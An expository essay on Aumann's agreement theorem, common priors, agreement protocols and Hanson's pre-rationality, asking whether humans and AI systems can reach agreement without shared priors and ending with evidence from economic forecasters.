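# Can AI systems and humans reach agreement without common priors?

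## What do a common prior and an agreement mean?

Aumann's agreement theorem is a result in probability theory about when rational people can disagree. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the game theorist Robert Aumann considered two people who start with the same probabilities for everything and then learn different things. He proved that they must assign the same probability to a claim if their probabilities for it are common knowledge, meaning that both know them, both know that both know them, and so on. This holds even if neither knows what evidence the other has seen.

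The theorem covers only people who start from the same probabilities, and a person and an AI system may well start from different ones. A person's first beliefs come from genes and upbringing, while an AI system's come from its training, and nobody has made sure that they match. How much this matters depends on how the original result uses the shared starting point, which a small example can show.

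### An example with nine states

A buried pipe has nine sections, numbered 1 to 9, and one of them has a fault. Two inspectors, A and B, want to know whether the fault is under the road, which crosses sections 3 and 4. Each possible location of the fault is a *state*, meaning one complete way the situation could be. Exactly one state is true, in this case state 1, though neither inspector knows this. An *event* is a set of states, so the event that the fault is under the road is {3, 4}.

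An agent's *prior* is the set of probabilities it gives the states before taking its private information into account. Both inspectors give each section a probability of 1/9, so they have a common prior. Under the *common prior assumption*, all agents' posteriors (their probabilities after learning something) come from one shared prior, so they differ only because the agents have different information. People have long disputed whether rationality requires a common prior.

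Each inspector also has a gauge. A's gauge shows whether the fault is in {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} or {7, 8, 9}. B's gauge divides the pipe into {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9}. Such a division is a *knowledge partition*, and its parts are *cells*. An agent cannot tell apart two states in the same cell. Each inspector knows how the other's gauge divides the pipe, but not its current reading.

When the fault is in section 1, A's gauge reads {1, 2, 3} and B's reads {1, 2, 3, 4}. An agent gets its *posterior* by conditioning the prior on what it has learned, which means dropping the states outside its cell and rescaling the probabilities of the rest to sum to 1. A has three equally likely sections left, one of them under the road, so her posterior for the event is 1/3. B has four left, two of them under the road, so his is 1/2.

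Each already knows the other's figure before anyone has spoken. A knows that the fault is in section 1, 2 or 3, and B's figure is 1/2 in all three cases. B knows that the fault is in section 1, 2, 3 or 4, so A's gauge reads either {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5, 6}, and her figure is 1/3 either way. Both therefore know that they disagree.

This does not contradict the theorem, because Aumann's condition is stronger. Something is *common knowledge* when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*, every student in a class knows that the instructor will be late, but each thinks that she alone knows. Once one of them says it aloud, it becomes common knowledge. In the pipe example, B's figure is not common knowledge, because B does not know that A knows it. B cannot exclude section 4. If the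 fault were there, A's gauge would read {4, 5, 6}, and she could not tell whether B's figure was 1/2 (fault in 4) or 0 (fault in 5 or 6).

Aumann gave a way to compute what is common knowledge without following the endless chain. The procedure starts with every state in A's cell containing the true state. It adds every cell of B's that overlaps this set, then every cell of A's that overlaps the result, and continues until there is nothing new to add. An event is common knowledge if it contains the whole resulting set. If the true state is 1, the procedure starts with {1, 2, 3}, then adds 4, then 5 and 6, then 7 and 8, then 9. So before the inspectors talk, their only common knowledge about the fault is that it is somewhere in the pipe.

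Now let them announce their posteriors in turn, honestly, with A going first.

| Speaker | Figure | States the announcement rules out | States still open to both in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/3 | 7, 8, 9 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 |
| B | 1/2 | 5, 6 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| A | 1/3 | 4 | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 1/3 | none | 1, 2, 3 |

A's first figure rules out sections 7, 8 and 9, because she would have said 0 if the fault were there. B's 1/2 likewise rules out 5 and 6. Neither inspector learns anything new about the fault from these two announcements, since both had already excluded those sections privately. A then repeats 1/3, and this does give B new information. If the fault were in section 4, A would have started with {4, 5, 6}, B's 1/2 would have ruled out 5 and 6, and she would now be certain and say 1. Because she says 1/3 instead, B can rule out section 4, and his figure falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

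When new information splits a cell in this way, the result is a *refinement* of the partition. After the third announcement, B's cell {1, 2, 3, 4} has split into {1, 2, 3} and {4}, and the inspectors agree. The fault is not actually under the road. Agreement guarantees only that their shared figure, 1/3, is right given what they know.

### Aumann's theorem

Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. He published the result "with some diffidence" because the proof is trivial once the framework is in place.

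The idea is about averages. If a third of the pupils in every classroom of a school wear glasses, then a third of the school wears glasses. If every pupil also comes by bus, and half of the pupils on every bus wear glasses, then half of the school wears glasses. These two conclusions cannot both be true. The classrooms represent A's cells, and the buses represent B's.

In the proof, *p* is the common prior, *E* is the event, and *P* is the set that Aumann's procedure produces from the true state. We assume that the two posteriors, *q*<sub>A</sub> and *q*<sub>B</sub>, are common knowledge.

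1. *P* consists of whole cells of A's partition, *P*<sub>1</sub>, *P*<sub>2</sub> and so on, which do not overlap. A's posterior is *q*<sub>A</sub> in each of them, so *p*(*E* ∩ *P*<sub>j</sub>) = *q*<sub>A</sub> · *p*(*P*<sub>j</sub>) for every *j*.
2. Adding these equations up gives *p*(*E* ∩ *P*) = *q*<sub>A</sub> · *p*(*P*).
3. *P* also consists of whole cells of B's partition, so in the same way *p*(*E* ∩ *P*) = *q*<sub>B</sub> · *p*(*P*).
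4. The left-hand sides of 2 and 3 are the same number, and *p*(*P*) is not zero. Hence *q*<sub>A</sub> = *q*<sub>B</sub>.

Step 4 requires the common prior. If A had a prior *p*<sub>A</sub> and B a different prior *p*<sub>B</sub>, steps 1 to 3 would still hold with each agent's own prior. They would show that *q*<sub>A</sub> is A's prior probability of *E* given *P*, and that *q*<sub>B</sub> is B's. But these two conditional probabilities could differ, so *q*<sub>A</sub> and *q*<sub>B</sub> would not have to be equal.

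The proof also relies on less visible assumptions. A and B must know each other's partitions to draw conclusions from each other's figures. Aumann did not consider this a real restriction, because a full description of a state includes what each person has learned in it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, gives the same answer but leaves unsolved the puzzle that agents whose brains store *n* bits would seem to need more than *n* bits to reason about all the states their brains could be in. The philosopher Harvey Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, adds that besides a shared prior, the proof requires the agents to commonly know which prior they share and that each of them updates by conditioning on it. This matters for people and machines in particular, because they could start from the same beliefs without either being able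 to know it.

### How talking leads to agreement

The theorem describes agents whose posteriors are already common knowledge. *We Can't Disagree Forever* (Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis, 1982) examines how they get there. It shows that if two agents with a common prior and finite partitions announce their posteriors back and forth, revising them after each announcement, they will reach the same posterior.

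In the pipe example, every announcement either splits a cell of the listener's partition or leaves the partition unchanged. A partition of nine states has at most nine cells, so the splitting must stop. Once neither agent's announcement would split a cell in any state, each agent's posterior is constant within every cell of both partitions, and therefore across all of *P*. The posteriors are then common knowledge, so by Aumann's theorem they are equal.

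Each agent changes its estimate by working out what the other must have seen in order to say what it said, not by compromising out of politeness. A review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* on the forum LessWrong gives an example in which two agents start out in agreement and talking still changes their estimates. A coin is equally likely to favour heads or tails, and lands on its favoured side 90% of the time. Someone flips it twice. Each agent sees one of the two flips at random and does not know which one the other saw. Both see heads, so both are 90% confident that the coin favours heads. When the first agent says so, the second infers that the first saw heads too, possibly on the other flip, and becomes about 94% confident.

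A probability alone also doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. In Aumann's example, two people who regard every bias of a coin as equally likely each toss it once, and one gets heads and the other tails. Their probabilities for heads on the next toss are then 2/3 and 1/3. When they exchange these probabilities, each can work out the other's toss, and both move to 1/2. But one person who tosses HHHT and another who tosses HTTT also arrive at 2/3 and 1/3. If neither knows how many tosses the other had, each may reasonably give more weight to their own evidence, and they may still disagree after the first exchange. They then have to use their shared prior about the number of tosses to compute new posteriors, announce those, and repeat the process until their probabilities match.

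Agents who reach agreement by announcing their probabilities may still not reach the conclusion they would reach by sharing all their information. The same LessWrong review gives an example in which Alice and Bob each roll a fair die in private and consider whether the two results match. Whatever they roll, each assigns a probability of 1/6. This is common knowledge from the start, so announcing it changes nothing, but they could settle the question by telling each other their rolls. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that such cases are rare. With probability 1, the announcements lead in one step to the posterior that pooled information would give. If the dice are even slightly biased, for example, each roll leads to a slightly different probability, so announcing the probability reveals the roll. In the pipe example too, the conversation takes several rounds only because A's probability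 is 1/3 in two different cells. But such cases are rare only if agents can state and interpret probabilities with unlimited precision, so the result matters little for people, who say "about a third".

Wei Dai's post *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement* concludes that two people would do better to tell each other what they have seen than to exchange probabilities. To learn anything from a stated probability, the listener must know the speaker's partition exactly, and the speaker must know that the listener knows it. A single mistake spoils every later inference. The advice seems right, and it doesn't contradict the theorem, since people who follow it still end up in agreement if they share a prior.

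Such a conversation could look like almost anything from outside. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis had already shown that two agents can repeat the same conflicting probabilities for any number of rounds and then suddenly agree. In *Rational Dialogues* (2023), they proved that any finite sequence of probabilities could open a conversation between two perfectly rational agents with a common prior, except that if one says 0 or 1, the other must agree at once. In one of their examples, the agents say 1/4 four times between them, appearing to agree, and then both say 3/4. An observer therefore cannot infer from the transcript of a deadlock alone that the two sides have different priors.

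### Approximate agreement

A conversation that must end may still last too long to be useful. Aaronson suspected that this was why honest, rational people go on disagreeing, and set out to measure how many messages agreement takes. In the worst case, agents must tell each other everything they know to agree exactly, so he relaxed the goal.

Let the *objective* be a function that gives each state a number between 0 and 1, whose expected value the agents try to agree on. For the inspectors it is 1 in states 3 and 4 and 0 elsewhere, and its expected value is just the probability of the event. Write *E*<sub>A</sub> and *E*<sub>B</sub> for the two agents' current expected values. They have reached *(ε, δ)-agreement* if

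Pr( |*E*<sub>A</sub> − *E*<sub>B</sub>| > ε ) ≤ δ,

that is, if their expected values differ by at most ε, except with probability at most δ. An *agreement protocol* is a rule for who says what to whom, and how each party updates, until they agree. Aaronson proved that the protocol of the pipe example, in which the agents take turns to announce their expected values, yields (ε, δ)-agreement after at most 1/(δε²) messages.

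The proof tracks the average square of an agent's expected value, taken over all the states and weighted by the prior. When A announces her expected value, B can combine it with what he knows. The average square of his new value exceeds that of hers by the average squared gap between the two values. For the inspectors, the average square starts at 2/27 for A. It is 3/27 for B once he has heard her, and 4/27 for A once she has heard him. After her next announcement, B's average square is also 4/27, so the gap is zero in every state and the process ends.

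Until the agents reach (ε, δ)-agreement, they differ by more than ε with probability more than δ, so the average squared gap is more than δε². Each message sent before agreement therefore raises the quantity by more than δε². The quantity cannot exceed 1, because expected values lie between 0 and 1, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages.

The bound does not depend on the number of states, so it would be the same whether the inspectors had nine sections of pipe or nine billion. This is surprising, because two agents who want to compute an arbitrary function of their joint knowledge, even approximately, must in general exchange a number of bits that grows with how much they know. Aaronson's agents have an easier task because they need only agree with each other, whether or not they are close to the true value.

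Aaronson's example is a forecast of whether unchecked global warming will raise sea levels by at least 30 centimetres by 2100. He remarks that the world would be a very different place if any two people could bring their estimates within 1/4 of each other, with probability 3/4, after an hour's talk. Putting ε = δ = 1/4 into the bound gives 64 messages, while ε = δ = 1/20 gives 8,000.

The messages can be short, even though an expected value may have endlessly many decimals. Aaronson shows this with a second protocol, in which both agents imagine an onlooker who shares their prior and hears the whole conversation but has no private information. Each agent says only whether its own expected value is well above, well below or near the onlooker's, which takes two bits. This protocol needs O(1/(δε²)) messages, which means that the number of messages is at most some fixed multiple of 1/(δε²), plus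 a constant, however small ε and δ become. The multiple in his proof is 3,072, which he did not try to reduce.

The common prior also matters because the probability δ in the definition is a probability under that prior. As Aaronson notes, the bound guarantees only that both agents expect to agree when they enter the conversation. If their shared prior is badly wrong about the world, they may fail to agree far more often than δ. If their priors differ, they may also disagree about how likely they are to fail.

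### Information, priors and values

The inspectors disagreed at first because they had read different gauges. This difference in *information* disappears when they talk. If B had started out thinking the sections under the road were more likely to fail than A thought, they might have both read both gauges and still given different figures, because their *priors* differed. Even after they settle on 1/3, A may want to dig up the road at once while B would rather wait, because B minds the closed road more and the leaking water less. This is a difference in *values*, since they agree on the probabilities but disagree about what to do.

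Aumann's theorem concerns only differences in information. It assumes a common prior and does not involve preferences. The same is true of Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's results and Aaronson's bound.

The cause of a real dispute is harder to identify, partly because people also make mistakes. Aumann observed that people who respect each other's opinions nevertheless "disagree heartily" about probabilities. He thought this could be taken as evidence against common priors, but not as conclusive evidence, since each person may suspect the other of systematic bias in working out a posterior. By Aaronson's bound, perfect reasoners with a common prior need only a modest number of messages to come close to agreement, so lack of time to talk is a poor explanation of lasting disagreement. Aaronson concludes that attention must return to where differences in priors come from. Aumann held that reconciling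 probabilities makes sense as an implicit exchange of information, but not if the parties' priors differ from the outset.

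## Does rationality require a common prior?

The game theorist John Harsanyi gave the classic defence of the common prior in papers from 1967 and 1968 on games whose players have different information. He held that people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Economists call this view the Harsanyi doctrine, and Aumann pointed out that it amounts to assuming a common prior. If the doctrine is right and a person and an AI system have different priors, at least one of them is irrational, and they should look for the mistake before anyone designs a protocol to work around it.

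Aumann relied heavily on the doctrine. In 1987 he argued that rational players will play a correlated equilibrium, a pattern of play in which nobody can gain by departing from what a private signal recommends. Hédoin (2016) notes in *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory* that this claim depends on the common prior assumption. The assumption was already widespread in economics. In *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors*, Hellman (2007) quotes Aumann's remark that writers sometimes "pay lip-service" to distinct priors in their definitions and then return to common ones in their theorems.

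### From equal information to equal beliefs

The defence has four steps.

1. A rational agent's probabilities depend only on its prior and on the information it has received.
2. If we take all the information away, only the prior is left.
3. Two rational agents with no information have nothing that could justify a difference between them.
4. They therefore have the same prior, and any later difference must come from information.

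The first step is the rule of conditioning. The second is a thought experiment, which has problems discussed below. The argument depends mostly on the third, which nearly restates the conclusion. Aumann later added little to it. Lederman quotes him describing the assumption in 1998 as the idea that "differences in probabilities should reflect differences in information only". The economist Robin Hanson, who defends common priors, complains in his post *Rationality Requires Common Priors* that some people simply declare this and others remain unpersuaded.

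Epistemologists debate a more general version of the third step. *Uniqueness* is the view that a body of evidence permits only one rational degree of belief in any given claim, while *permissivism* holds that it sometimes permits several. If uniqueness is true, rational people must share a prior, because the view also applies when they have no evidence. Its defenders argue that if the evidence allowed two opinions, holding one rather than the other would be as arbitrary as choosing by coin toss. Permissivists reply that people can weigh the same evidence by different reasonable standards. One person may trust simple hypotheses more than another does, or be more willing to risk error to believe more truths, and nobody has shown that only one combination of these standards is rational.

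Anyone who believes in uniqueness also has to say which prior is right. The obvious candidate gives every possibility the same probability, but the result depends on how we divide them. In the pipe example, nine equally likely sections give a probability of 2/9 that the fault is under the road. Someone who starts from two possibilities, under the road or elsewhere, gets 1/2. Sections may seem the more natural way to divide a pipe, but most questions people argue about have no comparable division. The dispute is still open. A permissivist can also be moderate, ruling out most priors as unreasonable but still allowing two agents to differ.

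### Why should probabilities be less personal than utilities?

In *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, Morris (1995) challenged his fellow economists to explain why they accept that utilities (how much an agent values each outcome) are personal, but not that probabilities are. If one person prefers tea and another coffee, economists don't assume that either is mistaken. In the standard theory of rational choice, developed by the statistician Leonard Savage, we derive both utilities and probabilities from the agent's own choices.

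An agent's choices do not reveal its probabilities and utilities separately. In this theory, the agent picks the action *a* with the highest total of *p*(*s*) · *u*(*a*, *s*), summed over the states *s*, where *p* is its probability and *u* its utility. If we replace *p*(*s*) with some other probability *q*(*s*) and multiply the utilities in that state by *p*(*s*)/*q*(*s*), the products stay the same, so the agent's choices do too. For example, an inspector who is quick to dig up a road may think a leak there is likely, or may think a leak there would be especially bad. Hanson notes that we can therefore attribute a common prior to any two agents if we are free to adjust their utilities. But we can just as easily attribute different priors to them, so this does not settle whether rationality requires a common prior.

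Hanson argues that we mean different things by beliefs and values. When we call a flood unlikely, we are not saying that it would matter little. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality*, a post on a discussion forum, adds that if two people discover that their beliefs differ only because of a genetic accident, it seems reasonable for them to average their beliefs. Averaging their values doesn't seem similarly reasonable. I would not rely heavily on this comparison, since the post also concedes that the line between beliefs and preferences is fuzzy. Still, it explains why a difference in probabilities calls for an explanation in a way that a difference in taste does not, since both people's probabilities concern the same fact. The explanation need not be a difference in information.

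### Beliefs that have no "before"

Before the deal in a card game, all the players know the same things, and a common prior describes what they believe at that moment. Two adults who disagree about the climate cannot point to a time when they both knew the same things. As Hellman remarks, people receive different sensory data from birth.

Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, argues that the common prior is a problem on either of two readings of Aumann's model. On the first, the states are only a notation for the agents' *belief hierarchies*, meaning what each agent currently believes about the facts, about the other's beliefs, and so on. Only one state is real, and the others are included because some agent cannot rule them out. A probability distribution over all of them, from before anyone knew anything, would then be nobody's belief. On the second reading, the agents really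 did have beliefs at an earlier stage. Gul calls this reading "distinctively non-Bayesian" and argues that the assumption that everyone's early beliefs were the same is still a problem. Dekel and Gul, in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, add that even good reasons for assuming a commonly known model are not reasons for assuming that the agents have a prior over its states.

Aumann replied in the same issue of the journal. As Hanson summarises the argument, rational agents with the same information should have the same beliefs, so common knowledge of rationality implies a common prior. This explains why someone might want the assumption, but it doesn't resolve Gul's difficulty, which was about what the assumption means for people who have only their present beliefs.

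### What a common prior means for present beliefs

In *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, Bonanno and Nehring (1996) found one using an example of Gul's. In the example, Ann knows whether it is raining and Bob does not. Bob's probability for rain is either 0.4 or 0.5, and Ann thinks these equally likely. All of this is common knowledge. There are four states, and the last column shows what a particular ticket would pay in each.

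| State | Raining? | Bob's probability of rain | Ticket pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 0.4 | £0 |
| 2 | yes | 0.5 | £22 |
| 3 | no | 0.4 | £20 |
| 4 | no | 0.5 | £2 |

Ann cannot tell state 1 from state 2, or 3 from 4. Bob cannot tell 1 from 3, or 2 from 4. Their beliefs could not have come from a single prior. To match Ann's beliefs, that prior would have to make 1 and 2 equally likely, and also 3 and 4. When Bob's probability is 0.5, he treats 2 and 4 as equally likely, so all four states would need the same probability. But when his probability is 0.4, he thinks 1 is less likely than 3, which contradicts this.

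Aumann's theorem does not reveal this, because the only event for which both people's probabilities are common knowledge is the trivial one that contains every state. The ticket does reveal it. Ann expects £11 whether it is raining (the average of £0 and £22) or dry (the average of £20 and £2). Bob expects £12 in both of his two cases, from 0.4 × £0 + 0.6 × £20 in one and 0.5 × £22 + 0.5 × £2 in the other. If Ann sells Bob the ticket for £11.50, it is common knowledge that each of them expects to gain 50 pence.

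In every finite model, a common prior exists exactly when the agents cannot have common knowledge that they all expect to gain from the same bet. This result assumes that agents give some probability to every state they cannot rule out, and that common knowledge does not divide the model into separate parts. Hellman credits Stephen Morris, Yossi Feinberg and Dov Samet with proving it independently. *Trade with Heterogeneous Prior Beliefs and Asymmetric Information* (Morris 1994) examines the related question of when new information leads people with different priors to trade.

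One half of the proof reuses the averaging argument. Suppose Ann and Bob have a common prior, and each expects to gain from a bet whatever they have learned. Then each one's gain, averaged over all the states under that prior, is positive. But whatever one wins the other loses, so the two averages add up to zero and cannot both be positive.

For the other half, Samet (1996), in *Common Priors and Markov Chains*, points to a simple observation behind all the proofs. Ann's present beliefs do not fix her prior, because any weighted average of her possible posteriors would lead to the same beliefs. If each probability distribution is a point in space, with one coordinate for each state, Ann's possible priors form a region with no dents or holes, and Bob's form another. A common prior is a point in both regions. If the regions do not meet, a flat surface can be fitted between them. That surface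 corresponds to a ticket and a price, with the ticket worth less than the price under every distribution on one side and more under every distribution on the other. Ann's possible posteriors all lie in her region and Bob's in his, so whatever they have learned, one wants to sell and the other wants to buy. Samet also gives a second test for a common prior, which uses what each agent expects the other to expect.

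This answers Gul's question about meaning, at least for finite models (the equivalence fails in some infinite ones). Saying that Ann and Bob have a common prior means that no such bet is available to them now, so nobody has to imagine them before they knew anything.

It doesn't show that they ought to have a common prior. The classic argument for obeying the laws of probability is that anyone who breaks them will accept a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Neither Ann nor Bob will do that alone, but together they will. A middleman could pay Ann £11.25 to issue the ticket, charge Bob £11.75 for it, and keep 50 pence in every state. This is a defect in how they act together if they share their money, as a person and an AI system that manages her savings in effect do. Otherwise, each is just backing an opinion. Actual bets are also uncertain evidence of different priors, since Hellman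 mentions errors, attitudes to risk and a lack of common knowledge as other reasons why the theory may not fit real markets.

### How much a finite number of questions can reveal

The betting test depends on common knowledge, which nobody can fully check because it involves infinitely many levels of knowledge about what others know. Lipman (2003), in *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors*, asked what a common prior implies for only the first *N* levels of belief: what each agent believes about the facts, what it believes about the other's beliefs, and so on.

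In finite models, the assumption of a common prior restricts agents' beliefs up to any given level only by requiring that their priors have the same *support*, meaning that no agent gives probability 0 to a state that another agent thinks possible. If that holds, then for any *N* there is a model with a common prior in which the agents' beliefs match the original ones at every level up to *N*.

In Lipman's example, a seller owns an asset worth either 1 or 2. The seller thinks it is worth 1 with probability 2/3, and the buyer thinks so with probability 1/3. Both probabilities are common knowledge. Neither party has private information, so the difference in probabilities means they have no common prior. The seller expects a value of 4/3 and the buyer 5/3, so both would gladly trade at 3/2.

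Lipman replaces this difference in priors with a difference in information. To match two levels of belief, he makes four copies of each state. In L1 to L4 the asset is worth 1, and in H1 to H4 it is worth 2. Both agents think all eight equally likely, and they have these partitions:

| Agent | Cells | Probability that the asset is worth 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller | {L1, L2, H1}, {L3, L4, H2}, {H3, H4} | 2/3, 2/3, 0 |
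| Buyer | {L1, H1, H2}, {L2, H3, H4}, {L3, L4} | 1/3, 1/3, 1 |

Suppose the true state is L1. The seller's probability is 2/3 and the buyer's is 1/3. The seller thinks the state could be L1, L2 or H1, and the buyer's probability is 1/3 in each, so the seller is certain of it. The buyer is likewise certain of the seller's probability. All of this matches the earlier example, but the match fails at the third level. The seller thinks the state might be L2, where the buyer would think it might be H3, where the seller would be certain that the asset is worth 2. With 2<sup>*N*</sup> copies of each state, the match holds up to level *N*. It can't hold at every level, because that would require infinitely many copies, which cannot all be equally likely.

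If we ask two agents about their beliefs about each other's beliefs, to any finite number of levels, we cannot prove that they lack a common prior unless one rules out something the other considers possible. Lipman's result therefore helps defend economists who assume a common prior. It is also a reason to doubt that we can learn much about people from the assumption, since people rarely keep track of more than a few levels.

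The result doesn't imply that the two agents will agree. Suppose they talk. In the original example, the seller says 2/3, the buyer says 1/3, and neither learns anything from the other, so they can repeat these figures forever. Now suppose the true state in the eight-state model is L1. The seller says 2/3, which rules out H3 and H4. In L2, L3 or L4 the buyer would now be certain that the asset is worth 1, so when the buyer says 1/3, this rules out those three states. The seller is left with L1 and H1 and says 1/2. This rules out H2, and the buyer says 1/2 too. More copies would make the conversation longer, but Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis's result guarantees that it would still end in agreement. Two situations can therefore look the same for as many levels as we like, even though talking resolves the disagreement in only one of them.

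### Where priors come from

Hanson's argument in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006) starts from the fact that a prior has a cause. Suppose you are convinced that fleas sing, and then learn that experimenters altered your brain to give you this belief. It would be irrational to keep it, even if it fits perfectly with everything else you believe. Hanson tries to turn this thought into a general condition on rational priors.

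Standard models have no room for it. They treat every agent's prior as common knowledge, so no agent can wonder which prior it might have had instead. Hanson therefore adds an imaginary earlier stage, at which an agent does not yet know what prior it or anyone else will receive. Its beliefs at that stage are its *pre-prior*, which gives a probability to every combination of a state and an assignment of priors to agents. Write *q*<sub>i</sub> for agent *i*'s pre-prior and *p*<sub>1</sub>, …, *p*<sub>N</sub> for the priors that the *N* agents receive. Agent *i* is *pre-rational* if, for every event *E*,

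*q*<sub>i</sub>(*E* | *p*<sub>1</sub>, …, *p*<sub>N</sub>) = *p*<sub>i</sub>(*E*).

Under this condition, if an agent at the earlier stage learned which prior each agent would get, its probabilities would exactly match those in its own actual prior. Hanson allows different agents to have different pre-priors. The condition only ties each agent's prior to its own beliefs about where priors come from.

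Every agent's prior appears on the left-hand side but only agent *i*'s appears on the right, so once agent *i* knows its own prior, it can learn nothing more about the world from the other priors.

In Hanson's example, two astronomers have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is infinite. Suppose the first gives this a probability of 0.8 and the second 0.3. Suppose also that the first believes their priors were equally likely to have been swapped, whatever the size of the universe. Then the actual assignment of priors is no better evidence of an infinite universe than the swapped one would be, so her pre-prior must give an infinite universe the same probability in both cases. But pre-rationality requires that probability to be 0.8 in the actual case and 0.3 in the swapped case, which is a contradiction. To keep her 0.8, she has to believe that the process that produced her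 prior made it track the actual size of the universe, and that her colleague's prior tracked it only to the extent that it resembled hers.

This is hard to believe about oneself. If genes make some people more optimistic than others, then by Mendel's laws chance determines which sibling gets which gene, regardless of whether optimism is justified. Hanson thinks the same is true of culture. We have little reason to think some children are better than others at picking up the more accurate attitudes from the adults around them, and if some children do notice more, that is a difference in information. He concludes that Bayesians who agree enough about the origins of their priors must have the same priors.

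Wei Dai objected with the case of a robot whose programmer tosses a coin to decide whether it will believe that coins land heads with probability 2/3 or 1/3. If the robot were pre-rational, it would have to think that this toss was a good guide to how other coins behave, which is absurd. Wei Dai took this to show that pre-rational agents must believe that a rational process created them. Hanson denied this and said the point was to take into account what one knows about one's creation. *Confusions Concerning Pre-Rationality* interprets him as saying that the robot should drop its odd belief when it learns about the toss, and would then be pre-rational.

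But the robot may not be able to do that. Nothing in its prior leads it to, and it breaks no law of probability by staying as it is. Wei Dai's more serious objection was that Hanson gives no method for getting from a flawed prior to a pre-rational one. Hanson replied that we have to collect conditions of rationality one at a time, and that a complete procedure is too much to ask. The discussion under the post also mentions the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that every chain of justification has to stop somewhere, so nobody can be required to give up a prior merely because some bias went into making it.

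I think these objections show that pre-rationality doesn't follow from coherence, but they do less to make the robot's position attractive. Few people would hold an opinion as firmly after learning that a coin toss had determined it.

### An inherited prior and a trained one

Hanson divides a human prior into tendencies that all humans share and individual variations. The shared tendencies may reflect something about the world, since humans might have evolved to be more pessimistic if our ancestors had lived in a harsher environment. Hanson therefore allows a person to keep them. He sees no such justification for individual variations, and suggests that priors should depend only on the average for the species. One commenter on the post objected that we have no reason to think the average is any better than the prior we already have. This objection seems right, but limited. Hanson's argument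 still gives two siblings a reason to distrust the difference between their priors, even though it does not establish which prior they should share.

In 1987 Aumann allowed "information" to include experience, upbringing and genetic makeup, so an optimist and her pessimistic brother can have a common prior and different information. But if the gene that makes her optimistic has nothing to do with the question, conditioning correctly on having it will not change her probability. Aumann's broad definition therefore saves the common prior only by counting as information something that, if Hanson is right, should not affect anyone's beliefs.

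A trained prior also has two parts. Developers usually start a language model from random numbers and then adjust them, first so that the model predicts text and later so that people or other programs rate its answers highly. The text would have been different if the world had been different, so much of what the model learns depends on the facts, and we could call it information. Like the programmer's coin, the random starting numbers and the order of the training examples do not depend on the facts. Two systems whose training differed only in these respects are in the same position as the two siblings, and Hanson's argument applies fully to them.

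The argument from swapping applies less neatly to a person and an AI system, because no lottery could have given each the other's prior. The forum discussion suggests a similar limit, that Hanson might not be able to defend a common prior with aliens.

Each party still has a reason to treat the other's prior as evidence and revise its own. A pre-rational party can keep its prior only if it thinks the other's prior provides no further information about the world. That is hard to believe about a system trained on far more text than anyone could read, or about a person whose expectations come from evolution and a lifetime among other people. How far each should revise its prior depends on how reliable it thinks training and upbringing are, which depends on its pre-prior, and Hanson allows pre-priors to differ. A person and an AI system who agreed in detail about how each acquired its first beliefs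 would have little reason to keep different ones. But nobody has shown that two rational agents must agree about how those beliefs arose.

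## Do people and AI systems start from the same beliefs?

Evidence can show how far people and AI systems actually differ in their priors, whatever rationality requires. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) presents a protocol for agents with different priors, arguing that we cannot expect AI systems to share a prior with every person on every task. Nayebi adds that a common prior is unlikely "even between two humans". The paper gives no data for either claim.

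### Why an answer does not reveal a prior

The inspectors in the pipe example differed only in their gauges. In a real disagreement, the parties can differ in their information, priors and quality of reasoning all at once.

A person's stated probability doesn't by itself reveal the prior she started from. Suppose an inspector sees a test result and says she is 80% sure of a leak, which is odds of 4 to 1. By Bayes' rule, her odds should be her prior odds multiplied by the *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable the result is if there is a leak than if there isn't. She could have started at 1 to 1 and used a ratio of four, or started at 2 to 1 and used a ratio of two. She could also have started at 1 to 1, known that the ratio was two, and overreacted. *PriorProbe* (2026), which concerns how individuals read facial expressions, describes this ambiguity as a central limitation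 of inferring priors by fitting a Bayesian model to people's behaviour.

A study of priors therefore needs people who have nearly the same information. Professional economic forecasters are good candidates because they all study the same public statistics. Opponents who have spent weeks telling each other what they know are also good candidates.

### Forecasters who see the same statistics

Patton and Timmermann's *Why do forecasters disagree?* (2010) uses Consensus Economics' monthly survey of 15 to 33 private-sector forecasters. The forecasters predicted US growth and inflation for each year from 1991 to 2008, once a month during the 24 months before that year ended.

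Forecasts made far in advance help to separate information from priors. This month's economic news is a good guide to the next few months but a poor one to the year after next, because growth tends to return to its long-run average. Forecasters who differed only in the news they had would therefore nearly agree about the distant future, but these forecasters disagreed most about it. The standard deviation of their growth forecasts averaged 0.42 percentage points 24 months ahead, 0.38 at 12 months and 0.07 at one month. For inflation, the figures were 0.44, 0.32 and 0.08.

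Patton and Timmermann fitted a model in which forecaster *i* predicts

ω · μ<sub>i</sub> + (1 − ω) · (the forecast that *i*'s data support),

where μ<sub>i</sub> is *i*'s own belief about the long-run average and ω is the weight on that belief. The weight rises as the data become a less reliable guide, so it is largest for distant years. The fitted values of μ<sub>i</sub> had a standard deviation of 0.38 points for growth and 0.53 for inflation. Statistical tests rejected the hypothesis that all forecasters had the same μ, but not the hypothesis that they all received the same signals. The second result is weak, because the estimates of how much signals differed are very imprecise. It matters more that, without differences in μ, the model fitted the growth forecasts badly at every horizon except the shortest.

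The case is weaker for inflation. The tests rejected the inflation model as a whole, partly because forecasters disagreed more about inflation over the next few months than the model predicted. News about inflation also fades slowly. Patton and Timmermann estimated a persistence of about 0.98 a month, which would leave some 63% of a signal after two years, so differences in information could still explain part of the long-range disagreement.

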